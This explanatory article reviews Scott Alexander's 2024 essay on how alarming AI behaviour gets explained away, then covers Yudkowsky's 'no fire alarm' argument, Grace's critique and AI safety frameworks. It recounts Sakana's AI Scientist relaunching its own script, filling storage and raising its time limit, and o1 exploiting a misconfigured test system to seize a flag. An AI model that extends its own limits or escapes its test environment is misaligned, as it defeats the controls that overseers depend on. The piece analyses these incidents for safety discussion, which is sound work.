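# "Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI": Scott Alexander on how alarming AI behaviour gets explained away

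## What did Sakana's AI Scientist and OpenAI's o1 do?

*Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI* is a short essay that the American psychiatrist and writer Scott Alexander posted on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, on 18 September 2024. He claims that frightening behaviour stops seeming frightening once a real AI has done it and people know how it came about.

Alexander based the essay on two episodes from the weeks before. In August 2024, the Tokyo company Sakana AI reported that its automated researcher had tried to extend a time limit. In September, OpenAI reported that its new model o1, code-named Strawberry, had reached the target of a security test in a way nobody had planned.

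Both systems are built on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. The model takes a sequence of tokens (pieces of text about the size of a word) and uses numbers set during training to compute a probability for each possible next token. The system generates sentences or computer code by repeatedly drawing a token according to these probabilities and adding it to the text.

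A model on its own only produces text. A coding agent combines a model with ordinary software that gives the model files, applies its edits, runs the code and returns any output or error message to the model. The code can do whatever the computer allows, so careful developers run it in a sandbox, a closed-off environment meant to limit what a program can reach.

People cared about a time limit because of two ideas from AI safety. Misalignment means that an AI pursues something other than what its makers or users intended. Instrumental convergence means that very different goals give an agent the same reasons to gain resources, access and freedom from interference. For example, a program for proving theorems and a program for selling shoes would both do better with more computing time, and neither could finish its work if someone switched it off. An AI that gives itself more time therefore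 seems, at first sight, to be doing what instrumental convergence predicts.

### The AI Scientist, August 2024

*The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu et al., 2024) describes a system that takes machine-learning research from idea to finished paper for less than $15 a paper. A person first supplies a template with a plotting script, an empty paper layout and working code for a small experiment, such as training a tiny language model on Shakespeare. A language model then proposes research directions, each with a description and a plan of experiments, and scores its own proposals for interest, novelty and feasibility. The system searches the published literature and drops any idea too close to existing work.

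The system uses Aider, an open-source coding agent, to plan a list of experiments and edit the code, which the system then runs. After each run, Aider receives the results, writes notes in the style of a lab journal and plans the next run, up to five times. If a run crashes or times out, the system returns the error to Aider to fix and allows up to four further attempts. Aider then writes the paper section by section from its notes and adds references. An automated reviewer built on OpenAI's GPT-4o scores the paper using the guidelines of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and the review can be used in the next round of ideas.

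Most of the papers were poor. On a scale where 6 means a weak acceptance, average scores ranged from 2.00 to 4.05 depending on the research field and the underlying model, and only one of the twelve combinations produced any paper that reached 6. (The system has since improved. Sakana AI has reported that one of the system's papers passed peer review for a conference workshop and that *Nature* published its research on the system.) But in 2024, attention went to a paragraph on safe code execution among the paper's limitations.

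Lu and colleagues wrote that in one run, the system added a call that relaunched its own experiment script. Each copy started another until someone stepped in to stop them. In another run, it changed the code to save a checkpoint, a stored copy of the model in training, at every update step, which filled nearly a terabyte of storage. In some cases, when experiments ran over the time limit, it tried to raise the limit instead of making the experiment faster. It also sometimes imported unfamiliar software libraries. The researchers admitted to "minimal direct sandboxing" and advised anyone running the system to isolate it, restrict its internet access and cap its storage.

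Sakana also reported a more benign example, which got less attention. Its researchers had forgotten to create the results folder in one of their templates, and the AI Scientist caught and fixed the resulting error in every run that produced a paper. For the system, a missing folder and an expired time limit are similar problems, because both stop the script from finishing and can be removed with an edit.

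Sakana AI's launch post described this more colourfully, under the title "The AI Scientist Bloopers". It said the system was "modifying and launching its own execution script" and "simply tried to modify its own code to extend the timeout period". Slashdot's *Research AI Model Unexpectedly Modified Its Own Code To Extend Runtime* (2024) repeated the original wording of a report by the news site Ars Technica, in which the system "began unexpectedly modifying its own code". In the version in *Sakana's AI Scientist Creates a Stir!* (2024), a notice from NISO, a standards body for libraries and publishers, the same sentence has the system "attempting to modify its own experiment code", and the added words "attempting" and "experiment" change the story a good deal.

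### Whose code was it?

Zvi Mowshowitz (2024), in *Danger, AI Scientist, Danger*, was alarmed. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, saw one pattern in the incidents: "More compute, more storage, more copies of itself." That was instrumental convergence, and the researchers were filing it under bloopers. (The title comes from the company's name, which resembles the Hebrew word for danger.)

But Mowshowitz also called the affair a "harmless toy example", and was glad that it showed a future problem without hurting anyone. The post ends by alluding to the old joke about a man in a flood who turns away two boats and a helicopter while he waits for God to save him. So the alarm was mostly about what might come later. It was also partly about the researchers letting a program write and run its own code with barely any containment, a criticism that applies whatever the model was doing.

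Alexander quotes Jimmy Koppel, who was unimpressed. Koppel pointed out that Aider works by showing a model an error and asking for a fix, so a model shown a time-out error will naturally remove the time-out. The loop's design supports this, since it sends time-outs and crashes back to Aider through the same channel. So does the screenshot that Sakana published. In it the model writes, with no hint of concealment, that a run timed out after 7,200 seconds, and proposes either a higher limit or some other way of handling time-outs.

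The most careful examination came from nostalgebraist, a user of the forum LessWrong, in a comment under Mowshowitz's post. Nostalgebraist read the code Sakana AI had released and found that the experiment script, which Aider is meant to rewrite, is in a separate file from the harness, the program that runs the script. Aider cannot change the harness, which enforces the time limit in the released version.

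However, the company's screenshot shows an edit to the experiment script, in timing code similar to that in the released templates. An earlier version had apparently kept a time limit inside the experiment, among the lines the AI was meant to change. Nostalgebraist also found no rule against changing the limit in the prompts or code comments, and nothing there that distinguished it from any other line.

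The script that relaunched itself has a similar explanation. The prompt told the model that "we will run the command" after each change, and gave the command. The developers meant that an outside program would run it, but the model seems to have treated running it as part of the requested change, and wrote the command into the script. According to nostalgebraist, the terabyte of checkpoints was the result of stupidity rather than a grab for resources, since the extra copies wasted time and storage without helping the experiment.

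Nostalgebraist acknowledged gaps in this reconstruction and asked the developers for clarification. The screenshots match none of the experiment logs in the released files. The older timing code is missing, and a comment in it could have marked the limit as fixed.

If the reconstruction is right, "edited its own code" is wrong in the sense most readers would understand it. The system edited the script of one experiment, which it was built to do. The language model's parameters and the program that runs The AI Scientist did not change. Alexander, relying on Koppel, played down the story but kept this claim, and was too generous in allowing that it was "not literally false". He also described the time limit as applying to writing a good paper, when it applied to running an experiment. Mowshowitz, Koppel and nostalgebraist all wrote before Alexander, so none of them was replying to his essay,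 which does not include nostalgebraist's findings.

The disputed version is still being repeated. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising behaviour by AI systems, retells the episode, and two of the original researchers are among its authors. It adds that the extension was from two hours to four. But it places the system in a "controlled sandbox", which is hard to reconcile with the 2024 admission, and it repeats the line about the execution script. The 2024 paper is more trustworthy on the containment, because its authors wrote it closer to the events and were admitting a weakness.

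Another commenter under Mowshowitz's post compared the model to a junior engineer who gets a failing test to pass by raising its time-out, out of misunderstanding rather than deceit. The same commenter doubted that the motive mattered much, because either way the program had moved a barrier that people had put between it and success. That seems fair, since the researchers wanted faster code and the program extended its time limit instead, which is misalignment on a small scale. But the episode is weak evidence of an AI seeking resources, because nothing shows that the model treated the time limit any differently from a missing folder.

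### o1, September 2024

OpenAI described the second episode in the system card for o1, the safety document that accompanies a new model. Before release, the company tested the model on hacking exercises in which it had to find a weakness in a target program and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the "flag". In one exercise, the target could not be reached by the planned route, and the testers had also misconfigured part of the surrounding test system. As The Decoder reported in *OpenAI classifies o1 AI models as "medium risk" for persuasion and bioweapons*, an early version of o1 found the misconfiguration and used it to gain access that the testers had not meant to give. It then used that access to get the flag without solving the puzzle.

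In passages Alexander quotes, OpenAI called this behaviour "benign", the kind of system administration and troubleshooting it expects a model to perform. OpenAI also said the behaviour showed "key elements of instrumental convergence and power seeking", because when the goal proved impossible, the model gathered more resources and used them to reach the goal in an unexpected way.

The two statements are compatible because they concern different things. "Benign" describes the stakes and the character of the act. No harm followed, and a human technician who found a service down might well have looked for another way in. The Decoder adds that, according to OpenAI, the test infrastructure stayed secure, and that the company added further protections. Instrumental convergence describes the structure of the act, in which a system meets an obstacle to its assigned goal and acquires means that nobody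 assigned. The theory holds that an ordinary goal, such as fetching a file, is enough to produce this behaviour without malice.

Alexander also played the episode down, saying that the testers had told a hacking AI to hack, had forgotten to tell it not to hack them, and had set up their computer so badly that hacking them was easy. o1 was also a weak hacker. It could solve some high-school-level exercises but no college-level ones, and OpenAI rated its cybersecurity risk as low.

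Even so, o1's behaviour is the stronger evidence. The AI Scientist edited a file it had been given to edit, and the line it changed may not have been marked as special. o1 ended up with access to the system running its exercise, which was meant to be separate from the exercise itself. It found this route after the planned one failed, and used the new access to get the flag. The AI Scientist did not have to search for another route, because its loop gave it the error and prompted it for a fix. There is also less doubt about the facts in o1's case. OpenAI said the cause was a misconfiguration, which is embarrassing for a developer to volunteer, whereas Sakana AI's description of its screenshot does not match the code it released.

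Of the two cases, the o1 test is also more like the July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) covers that attack.

o1 tried to get the flag because the testers had told it to, and nothing in OpenAI's description suggests that it had a goal of its own. Nor had anyone told it that the test system was off limits. The episode is therefore little evidence that AIs have secret aims. It bears more directly on the worry that an AI given a goal will use whatever is around it to achieve that goal, including its testers' equipment.

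## Why does Alexander think no AI behaviour will seem scary?

Alexander found both episodes dull, and he spends the rest of his Astral Codex Ten essay worrying about how easily he dismissed them. People had long thought that an AI editing its own code or hacking its way out of a test would be a sign of serious trouble. Now AIs had apparently done both, and he could explain each case away in a paragraph. He starts with intelligence, where he thinks the same thing had already happened.

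### The tests that machines passed

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a game to replace the question of whether machines can think. A judge exchanges typed messages with two hidden parties, a person and a machine, and tries to tell which is which. Alexander says language models either passed this test a year or two before he wrote or would pass it a year or two later. He says that either way, nobody would care, and people would decide it had been a bad test.

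In the 1970s some scientists also suggested that a machine would be truly intelligent if it could beat humans at chess. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 by searching through enormous numbers of possible moves, which did not look like intelligence at all. In the 2010s several AI scientists hoped that Winograd schemas, sentences with a pronoun that takes understanding to interpret, would be a good test of intelligence. In "The trophy does not fit in the suitcase because it is too big", the reader has to work out that "it" is the trophy. One of OpenAI's GPT models solved these easily. The scientists suspected that its training data had contained the answers, and Alexander allows that they may have been right. But as far as he knows, nobody still says that such models cannot handle pronouns, and nobody thinks pronouns are the essence of intellect.

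Then people proposed art, poetry, new mathematical proofs, hard scientific problems and winning someone's love. According to Alexander, AI managed all of these "in the most ambiguous way possible". Google DeepMind's AlphaFold worked out the shapes of proteins, but people called that mechanical. AlphaGeometry, also from DeepMind, found new proofs, but only of a narrow kind that interested hardly anyone. (He could not write that about AI mathematics now. In 2026 AI systems proved results that mathematicians had wanted for decades.)

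Once a machine has an ability, people tend to stop counting it as intelligence. This habit is older than the essay and is usually called the AI effect, though Alexander does not use the term.

Some of these retreats were better justified than others. When Alexander studied philosophy, around 2004, a popular view was that a computer was probably conscious if it said so without anyone having programmed it to. Language models without their makers' filters constantly say they are conscious, and people laugh it off. Dropping the test was reasonable, because it assumed that the machine couldn't have learned to say this from people, and language models learn from a vast amount of writing by people who describe themselves as conscious.

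Commenters under the essay thought Alexander was too generous to the machines about the Turing test. One pointed to a sample dialogue in Turing's paper, in which the judge asks whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in a sonnet. Surviving that kind of cross-examination is much harder than fooling someone who is not paying attention. Another commenter asked ChatGPT for a ten-word sentence about cats and got nine words in two of three tries. ChatGPT also agreed when the commenter falsely said that one of the nine-word sentences had twelve words.

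A third commenter cited a 2024 experiment in which people talked for five minutes with either a human or a machine. They judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time, compared with 67% for real humans. ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that mostly turned its users' statements into questions, was judged human 22% of the time. So when Alexander wrote, a model could fool an ordinary person in a short chat about half the time, but a determined judge still had ways to tell it was a machine.

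Alexander also predicted that AI would pass two remaining tests and that people would dismiss the results. In a few years, he wrote, one of Sakana's papers would barely meet a real journal's standard, and nobody would be convinced of anything. An AI would also invent something, perhaps a slightly better jet engine, by generating a million ideas and filtering them, and everyone would call that meaningless. The prediction about papers has nearly come true, though a conference workshop is usually easier to get into than a journal, and the *Nature* article was the researchers' own account of the system.

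### Three explanations

Alexander offers three possible reasons for this history. Intelligence may be unexpectedly easy to imitate, as ELIZA's simple trick suggests. Human egos may be so fragile that people will never credit a machine with intelligence. Or "intelligence" may be a meaningless concept, because anything intelligent looks like search, statistics or pattern matching once we know how it works, and then it no longer impresses us.

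Alexander endorses all three explanations. He says a single advance usually feels like a trick, but many advances together make doubters seem to be unfairly changing their standard for intelligence. When he considers the whole history as soberly as he can, he leans towards thinking that we have broken intelligence down into unintelligent parts.

These explanations fit together less well than he implies. If "intelligence" means nothing, ELIZA cannot have imitated it without having it, because there was nothing to lack. *What I'm Reading*, a short reply on the personal blog Rad Geek People's Daily, also objects to calling the concept meaningless. It suggests that Alexander may have shown that intelligence is a complex concept with fuzzy edges, whose parts do not always have the features that distinguish the whole. Plenty of concepts are like that and still mean something. This seems right to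 me as a matter of ordinary usage, since understanding English is a real ability even though no single neuron has it.

In Alexander's defence, his argument rests on a claim about people, that they stop being impressed by an AI once they can see how it works. This can be true even if the concept is meaningful. Rad Geek People's Daily agrees with him about how people react, and calls the moving goalposts a big problem that ought to trouble anyone who proposes a test of intelligence.

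Several commenters asked why Alexander had left out a simpler possibility, that the models really are intelligent or close to it. He nearly suggests this in his last explanation. If human thought is also made of search, statistics and pattern matching, then finding them in a machine is no reason to deny that it thinks.

### From intelligence to danger

In 2010, Alexander says, it was easy to describe a dangerous AI. It would lie to users to achieve its goals and do things its creators had neither programmed nor wanted. It would try to edit its own code to gain power, or hack out of its testing environment. By September 2024, in his view, AI had done all of this. Every language model made things up. Microsoft's Bing chatbot had declared its love for a New York Times reporter and tried to break up his marriage. The AI Scientist and o1 came later. All of it was boring, because people could see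 an ordinary cause in each case.

Alexander then imagines a year, "20XX", in which everyone knows that AIs sometimes try to escape onto the internet, manipulate their users and hide this from their programmers to avoid being switched off. Nobody is frightened or thinks that Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two writers known for early warnings about advanced AI, were right after all. People treat GPT-6's occasional attempts to upload itself into an F-16 and bomb something as a routine software problem, like Excel sometimes turning things into dates, and leave it to the cybersecurity staff.

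Alexander says the F-16 is partly a joke, and he presents the whole scene as something he "can't quite rule out". That doesn't support his conclusion that "nothing will ever seem scary after a real AI does it", because the conclusion covers every future case and the scene is only one possibility.

Alexander writes of these dismissals, "I can't even say this is wrong." He thinks it would have been silly to declare intelligence solved when ELIZA treated its first "patient", and he does not want to live in fear of GPT-4 because it invents journal references. But he complains that one reasonable dismissal after another makes it hard to draw a red line, a behaviour named in advance as the point at which development must stop or change.

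Some commenters noticed a weakness in the step from intelligence to danger. Whether Deep Blue is intelligent is partly a question about a word and doesn't affect how well it plays, but whether an AI is dangerous depends on what it will do. One commenter therefore thought people should have argued about effectiveness instead of intelligence, and complained that they go from "it is not really intelligent" to "so it is no threat". Another answered that people can dismiss effectiveness just as easily, by saying that the AI was only solving the problem it had been given. That is a fair answer, but we can at least measure parts of effectiveness, such as whether an AI can design better chips or choose better settings for training the next model.

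### Is a hallucination a lie?

Some of the danger signs on Alexander's list fit actual AI behaviour only loosely, especially lying. A lie, in the usual sense, is a statement that the speaker believes is false and makes in order to deceive. Alexander calls "hallucination" a polite misnomer. He says that when researchers isolate the concept of honesty inside a model, they find that the model "knows" it is lying, and that its goals are to be helpful and to get high scores from human raters.

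If a model does contain an internal signal that separates honest answers from dishonest ones, that would show that some false answers are more like bluffing than honest mistakes, but not that all of them are. One commenter described ChatGPT attributing a comedy sketch to the wrong work, then summarising the sketch fairly accurately after a correction but still misattributing it, which looks like confusion. Training a model on raters' scores also doesn't prove that it has high scores as a goal and chooses falsehoods to reach it. The training may only have made confident answers more common.

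People in 2010 worried about an AI that deceives as part of a plan. Invented references are not that kind of deception, so anyone who stays calm about them has not changed their standard for what is scary.

Another sign on the list, doing things that nobody programmed or wanted, describes Bing's behaviour, but it also describes every software bug. The AI Scientist probably did not edit itself in the sense people feared, so o1's hacking is the closest match to those fears. In 2024, then, one of the four signs had appeared in roughly the form people had feared, and the case was mild. This is little evidence for how people would react to the other three.

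### Does an explanation make an AI safer?

Knowing why an AI did something alarming can be a good reason to relax. If it escaped because of one badly configured machine, the testers can fix the machine. But an explanation can also show that the behaviour will come back. A model that removes a time limit because it treats every obstacle as an error to fix may remove a safety check too.

One commenter gave an ordinary explanation for o1's behaviour. Programmers on the help site Stack Overflow often advise logging in to the host system and changing something, so the model had probably seen this many times. That makes the episode less mysterious, but it also suggests that other models trained on similar text will try the same thing, and badly configured computers are not rare.

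Another commenter recalled the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted broom floods the house by doing as it was told. Fears about AI have always included machines causing disasters by following bad instructions, so "it was only following its instructions" describes that danger and is no reassurance.

Knowing roughly how a system works is also different from knowing what it will do. A commenter who had used the image generator Midjourney for a long time argued that such models have patterns a user can learn. Another replied that usually getting the picture you want is very different from trusting your life to software that steers a car on a motorway. Aircraft engineers can work out in advance how a flight system will behave across the conditions that matter, but nobody can do that with a large language model, even though the principle of predicting the next token is simple to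 state.

### How weak evidence adds up

A small calculation shows how each dismissal can be reasonable while the overall result is wrong. The numbers are illustrative and are not Alexander's.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 5% chance that advanced AI will be seriously dangerous. Then an AI does something odd that is 1.5 times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating beliefs, the person should multiply their odds by 1.5. The odds rise from 5:95 to 7.5:95, which is a probability of about 7%, and a change that small is easy to dismiss.

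Ten independent episodes of the same strength multiply the odds by 1.5 ten times, or by about 58 in total. The odds are then roughly 288 to 95, a probability of about 75%. A person who treats each episode as no evidence and stays at 5% makes a small mistake every time and ends up about 70 percentage points too low.

But episodes with no evidential weight leave the belief at exactly 5%, however many there are. GPT-4's invented references may well be an example, since a harmless model and a dangerous one would both produce them. So Alexander is right not to worry about them.

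Real episodes are neither independent nor equally strong evidence. Companies build their models in similar ways from similar text, so two incidents may have a single cause. If ten stories contain only three independent pieces of evidence, the 5% rises to about 15% instead of 75%. o1's behaviour is also stronger evidence than the AI Scientist's. People hear mostly about the strange cases, because nobody writes a blog post about the many runs in which an AI reaches its time limit and stops. Those runs are evidence too, and they may point the other way.

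At least one commenter seems to have added things up this way. This person had worked on language software since long before the current models, became frightened around 2022 by the speed of progress, decided that Bostrom and Yudkowsky had been "at least kinda right", and joined a local AI safety group. Mowshowitz was also alarmed by the AI Scientist, though he called it a toy example. So even in 2024, some things AIs had already done still seemed scary to some people.

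### Would people shrug off a disaster?

Several commenters thought the acts on Alexander's list seemed mild because they were mild. One wrote that a research program that escapes its lab and does some useless science is obviously less frightening than one that tries to bomb Cleveland with an F-16, and that people would not dismiss the bombing. Another accused Alexander of extrapolating a trend of harmless slips to an absurd extreme, and of defending this only by saying that he could not rule it out.

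The best answer came from a commenter who works in IT security at a bank. The commenter thinks something like Alexander's vision has already happened to the internet. Automated programs attack any new server within minutes. Others search public code for passwords published by accident. On the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, programs watch for profitable transactions and copy them so fast that they can take the money from a theft in progress before the thief does. Most people never think about this because a few protections keep it away from them and it all happens inside computers.

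That supports Alexander only up to a point. People can get used to damage that is spread out and hard to see, but they do not get used to plane crashes, even though investigators often find an ordinary cause. A large, visible disaster would probably frighten people however well they understood it, so Alexander's "nothing will ever seem scary" is too strong. His argument works much better for the small incidents that might come before a disaster.

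One commenter found the F-16 joke reassuring. Security staff already know how to keep unauthorised people out of fighter jets, so if AI is just another problem for them, it can do only the sort of damage a human intruder could. Another commenter replied with a story in which an AI keeps trying to steal computing power to improve itself. The first attempts fail and people dismiss them, but a later one succeeds. The disagreement is about whether AI's abilities will grow faster than the defences against it. If they do not, it is sensible to treat these incidents as routine faults.

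Others defended moving the goalposts. One commenter said the people who drew the early red lines did not know how machines might cross them. Another said science works by asking a question, learning that it was badly framed, and asking a better one. This commenter also thought sceptics who make clear predictions deserve some credit for taking the risk. But a third asked why a failed prediction always leads to a new prediction and never to rethinking the ideas behind it.

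That question is hard to answer as long as people can revise a test after seeing the result. One commenter suggested sealing a list of worrying tasks in a box and opening it whenever a new model comes out. Developers could not train a model to pass a test they had not seen, and whoever wrote the list could not quietly change it afterwards. Another commenter proposed as a threshold a general-purpose model that is truly good at hacking and that anyone can download. The commenter argued that somebody would connect such a model to the internet, and that it would do harm whether or not anyone agreed it was intelligent.

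## Is this the same as saying there is no fire alarm?

Alexander's claim resembles one that Eliezer Yudkowsky made in an October 2017 essay. Yudkowsky argued that there is no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can. Both expect people to stay calm for too long, but Yudkowsky thinks uneasy people hold back until it is socially safe to act, whereas Alexander thinks the unease goes away.

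### The smoke-filled room

Yudkowsky starts from an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. Students were filling in a questionnaire when smoke began to enter the room through a vent. Some were alone, some were in groups of three participants, and others were with two actors told to ignore the smoke.

Among the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with 10% of those sitting with passive actors. Somebody reported it in only three of the eight groups of three, or 38%. If three people each had a 75% chance of reporting the smoke and acted independently, at least one would report it in more than 98% of groups, since the chance that none would is 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25, or under 2%. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Beyond fire alarms*, a later reply to Yudkowsky, quotes the 1968 paper's finding that only one of the 24 people in these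 groups reported the smoke in the first four minutes, and only three ever did.

Yudkowsky attributes this to pluralistic ignorance, in which each person stays calm because the others look calm. Nobody wants to seem panicky, so everyone tries to look calm while checking how the others react. He had discussed the experiment in an earlier essay, now on the site Read the Sequences, where he quotes the psychologist Robert Cialdini. Cialdini explains that an emergency is often not obvious, so people look to others for clues and forget that the others are doing the same.

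Yudkowsky thinks a fire alarm breaks the deadlock by creating common knowledge, since everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has too. He points out that most alarms are false, which makes an alarm weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door, but people still walk out because nobody will think them foolish for it.

The participants gave a different explanation afterwards, which *Beyond fire alarms* (Katja Grace, 2021) quotes from the paper. Those who had not reported the smoke said they had decided it was not a fire. Many took it for steam or air-conditioning vapour, and two thought it was a "truth gas" meant to make them answer honestly. Almost all of them said they had paid little attention to the other people in the room. Latané and Darley leaned towards the idea that people with calm companions fail to see the smoke as dangerous.

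Yudkowsky answers that people misread their own feelings and mistake a fear of looking silly for doubt about the fire. He may be right, but if the students described themselves correctly, the experiment fits Alexander's account about as well as Yudkowsky's, because a harmless explanation had removed their fear. The students were guessing, though, while Koppel's explanation of the AI Scientist was based on how its coding agent works.

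### Why Yudkowsky expects no alarm

The essay addresses people who thought AGI was too far off to work on yet. Yudkowsky borrows computer scientist Stuart Russell's reply that if we knew aliens would land in thirty years, we would start preparing now. Anyone who prefers to wait must be waiting for a sign, and Yudkowsky argues that no agreed sign will come.

Yudkowsky's first evidence is historical. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky chose these cases because the experts were wrong, so they can't be used to estimate how often experts are wrong. He concedes that people also said flight was decades away when it really was. The cases do support the narrower point that an invention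 can feel equally distant to the people working on it whether it is fifty years off or two.

People outside the leading project are in a worse position because they don't know what its members know. Researchers also tend to judge the future by how hard their work is today. Yudkowsky asked on Twitter how many years it takes before one graduate student can do in a week anything the whole field could once do with neural networks. The most common answer was five.

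Yudkowsky also doubted that confident forecasts had much thought behind them. At a conference where a panel of well-known researchers agreed that AGI was very far off, he asked for the least impressive thing they were sure AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them offered answers, which were a robot emptying a dishwasher without breaking anything and a score of 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, the pronoun puzzles that Alexander later used as an example. A few months afterwards a new method reached about 70% on the schemas, so that prediction had not failed when Yudkowsky wrote, but it looked less safe.

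Yudkowsky gave another example, a survey of 352 AI researchers. Some were asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and they gave a 50% chance of this within 44 years. Others were asked the same about every *occupation*, and their answer was 121 years. Yudkowsky took this to mean that the researchers were giving numbers they had no way to estimate. Question order may explain part of the gap, because the second group had first been asked about particular jobs and may have felt they had to give a later date for all occupations than for any one of those jobs.

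Yudkowsky is kinder to the sceptics than Alexander is when he discusses the AI effect. He says the first impressive tasks that machines master will be the ones whose difficulty people had most overestimated. When Deep Blue won at chess, people learned much more about how easy chess was than about progress in AI, so it was reasonable for them to be less impressed than they had expected.

The same selection should apply to signs of danger, although Yudkowsky doesn't say so. The first AI to escape a test will probably be one whose test was easy to escape, as o1's was. So we should expect the *first* case of any frightening behaviour to have a dull explanation whether or not later cases will be worse, and that explanation should reassure us less than it seems to.

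Yudkowsky concludes that people will always be able to dispute the signs that AGI is near. No event short of a running AGI will convince everyone and make everyone know that the others are convinced. He thinks it may become respectable, shortly before AGI arrives, to say that it is ten or fifteen years away, but he expects serious people to still dispute it then.

### Hidden worry and absent worry

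In his Astral Codex Ten essay, Alexander distinguishes his view from the usual complaint: "It's not that AIs will do something scary and then we ignore it." Suppose a company announces tomorrow that its AI has broken out of a test. If Yudkowsky is right, many researchers will worry privately, but they will say little until they see how their colleagues react and do little until someone respected acts first. They would report more worry in an anonymous survey than they express in public.

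If Alexander is right, the survey would find some worry on the first day and much less after the company published the cause. People would say publicly that somebody had misconfigured a server, and they would believe it, so they would see no reason to act.

The presence of other people matters in the fire alarm argument but hardly at all in Alexander's. The smoke experiment suggests that someone alone with the evidence is more likely to react. But a person reading a technical report alone can lose interest in an incident as easily as a conference full of people. Alexander himself found o1's escape dull, though he was writing for a blog where it was hardly embarrassing to worry about AI.

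So the two problems need different remedies. Worried people who are keeping quiet need to know that others are worried too, and an open letter or a famous scientist speaking up can show them. Yudkowsky advised people to stop waiting and act despite the discomfort. None of this would help someone who has sincerely stopped worrying. That person would need a record of what they once found alarming, and a reason to ask whether explaining the behaviour makes it less likely to happen again.

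The essays also concern different facts. Yudkowsky's fire alarm would signal that AGI is *near*, whereas a warning shot is an incident that shows AI is *dangerous* while doing limited harm. When DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the best human Go players, the win was evidence about how near AGI was, but it threatened nobody. o1's behaviour was evidence of danger, but its hacking was too weak to indicate much about when AGI would arrive. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* mentions that some people saw the release of ChatGPT as a partial alarm, because it raised public awareness and was followed by a large increase in attention to AI safety.

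The stories about Wright and Fermi therefore give no reason to think that people will ignore a warning shot. Yudkowsky has a separate argument for that, which he calls the law of continued failure. He says that a country careless enough to protect all its bank accounts with nine-digit passwords stored as plain text will not suddenly become careful after thieves publish a hundred million of those passwords. This is more an analogy than a law, and there are counterexamples.

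### Grace's objections

Several of those cases come from Grace, who agreed "forcefully" with about half of Yudkowsky's essay but disagreed with the part about fire alarms. Her first objection is that real fire alarms often fail to do what he describes. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, the participant sitting with actors stayed put even though an alarm was also ringing. In 1979, ten people died in a fire at a Woolworths store in Manchester, all of them in the restaurant. An evacuation expert has said that diners who could hear the alarms thought they had time to finish their meals.

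The film is weak evidence. The researchers never wrote up the rerun, and the film doesn't show a group of only real participants, which is the case that matters most. The Manchester fire is stronger evidence, though Grace was unsure how well supported the story about the diners was.

Grace thinks that when fire alarms do work, they work in several ways. They wake people who are asleep, and their noise is unpleasant to sit through. In schools and dormitories, someone in authority will also be annoyed with anyone who stays. Sometimes an alarm gives a cautious person something to point to besides a hunch. Most of these effects come in degrees, so people don't need one decisive moment. For example, one person asks whether that is smoke, another sniffs and frowns, and the concern grows or dies down from there.

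Grace thinks societies handle risks in much the same way. She found no single alarm behind the early concern about genetic engineering or the ozone layer. For ozone, a few worried people investigated, the US National Academy of Sciences backed them in 1976, and several countries then banned the chemicals responsible.

Grace also questions whether the students were hiding fear. In an earlier experiment by the same psychologists, people were slower to help someone having a seizure if they thought others could hear it too. Fear of looking foolish explains that poorly, because the others could not see their response. Many things unrelated to danger, such as wearing a cape or being the first to dance, are just as hard to do in front of people. Grace calls people in this wider condition "groupstruck". She adds that the groups may have judged well and that people on their own may be too jumpy.

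One commenter on LessWrong agreed that natural alarms are rare and said that this was the problem. The commenter asked why, if people coordinate so well without alarms, Covid-19 got so bad and the planet is still warming. These examples show that gradual concern can be much too slow. They don't show that an alarm would have fixed this, since people can agree that a danger is real and still disagree about who should pay to prevent it. Grace herself wrote that she expected people to act together too late on AI.

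Grace's critique doesn't refute the experimental result or the advice to suspect one's own calm when everyone else is calm. It is a stronger objection to the idea that people are stuck until an alarm sounds. By 2026, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki had both signed a letter asking for a way to slow the most advanced AI development if necessary (Fortune, 2026). Worry about AI had become respectable at the top of the industry over several years, much as Grace described.

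### Drawing the line beforehand

Grace also points out that people *build* fire alarms. People write a university's evacuation rules long before there is any smoke, and they don't look frightened doing it. She suggests doing the same for AI, by choosing measurable thresholds early and getting people with authority to agree on what should happen when a model reaches one.

Deciding in advance what counts as alarming is also the obvious answer to Alexander's closing complaint that red lines have become hard to draw. A soothing explanation afterwards should then matter less.

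Company safety frameworks are meant to work like this. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says the policy defined levels of ability and the protections each would require. If Anthropic could not put the protections in place before a model reached the next level, it would pause development and deployment. Such frameworks later became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

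*The Problem*, an essay about superintelligence, quotes a threshold that Anthropic associated with its fourth level: an AI "unambiguously capable" of copying itself, gathering resources and avoiding shutdown in the real world indefinitely. Instrumental convergence predicts roughly these behaviours. The threshold tests ability, so it doesn't matter why a model did something on a particular day. But such a test can miss bad behaviour by a weak model like o1.

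The thresholds had some effect. In May 2025 Anthropic applied its third level of protection for the first time, to Claude Opus 4, because its tests suggested the model might help a novice make a biological weapon. Anthropic acted without being certain, which Yudkowsky feared people would not do. But it had the protections ready and could still release the model, so this was a much easier step than a pause.

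Anthropic dropped its promise to pause on 24 February 2026. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a public safety roadmap, risk reports and provisions for outside review, and separates the company's own commitments from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by July.

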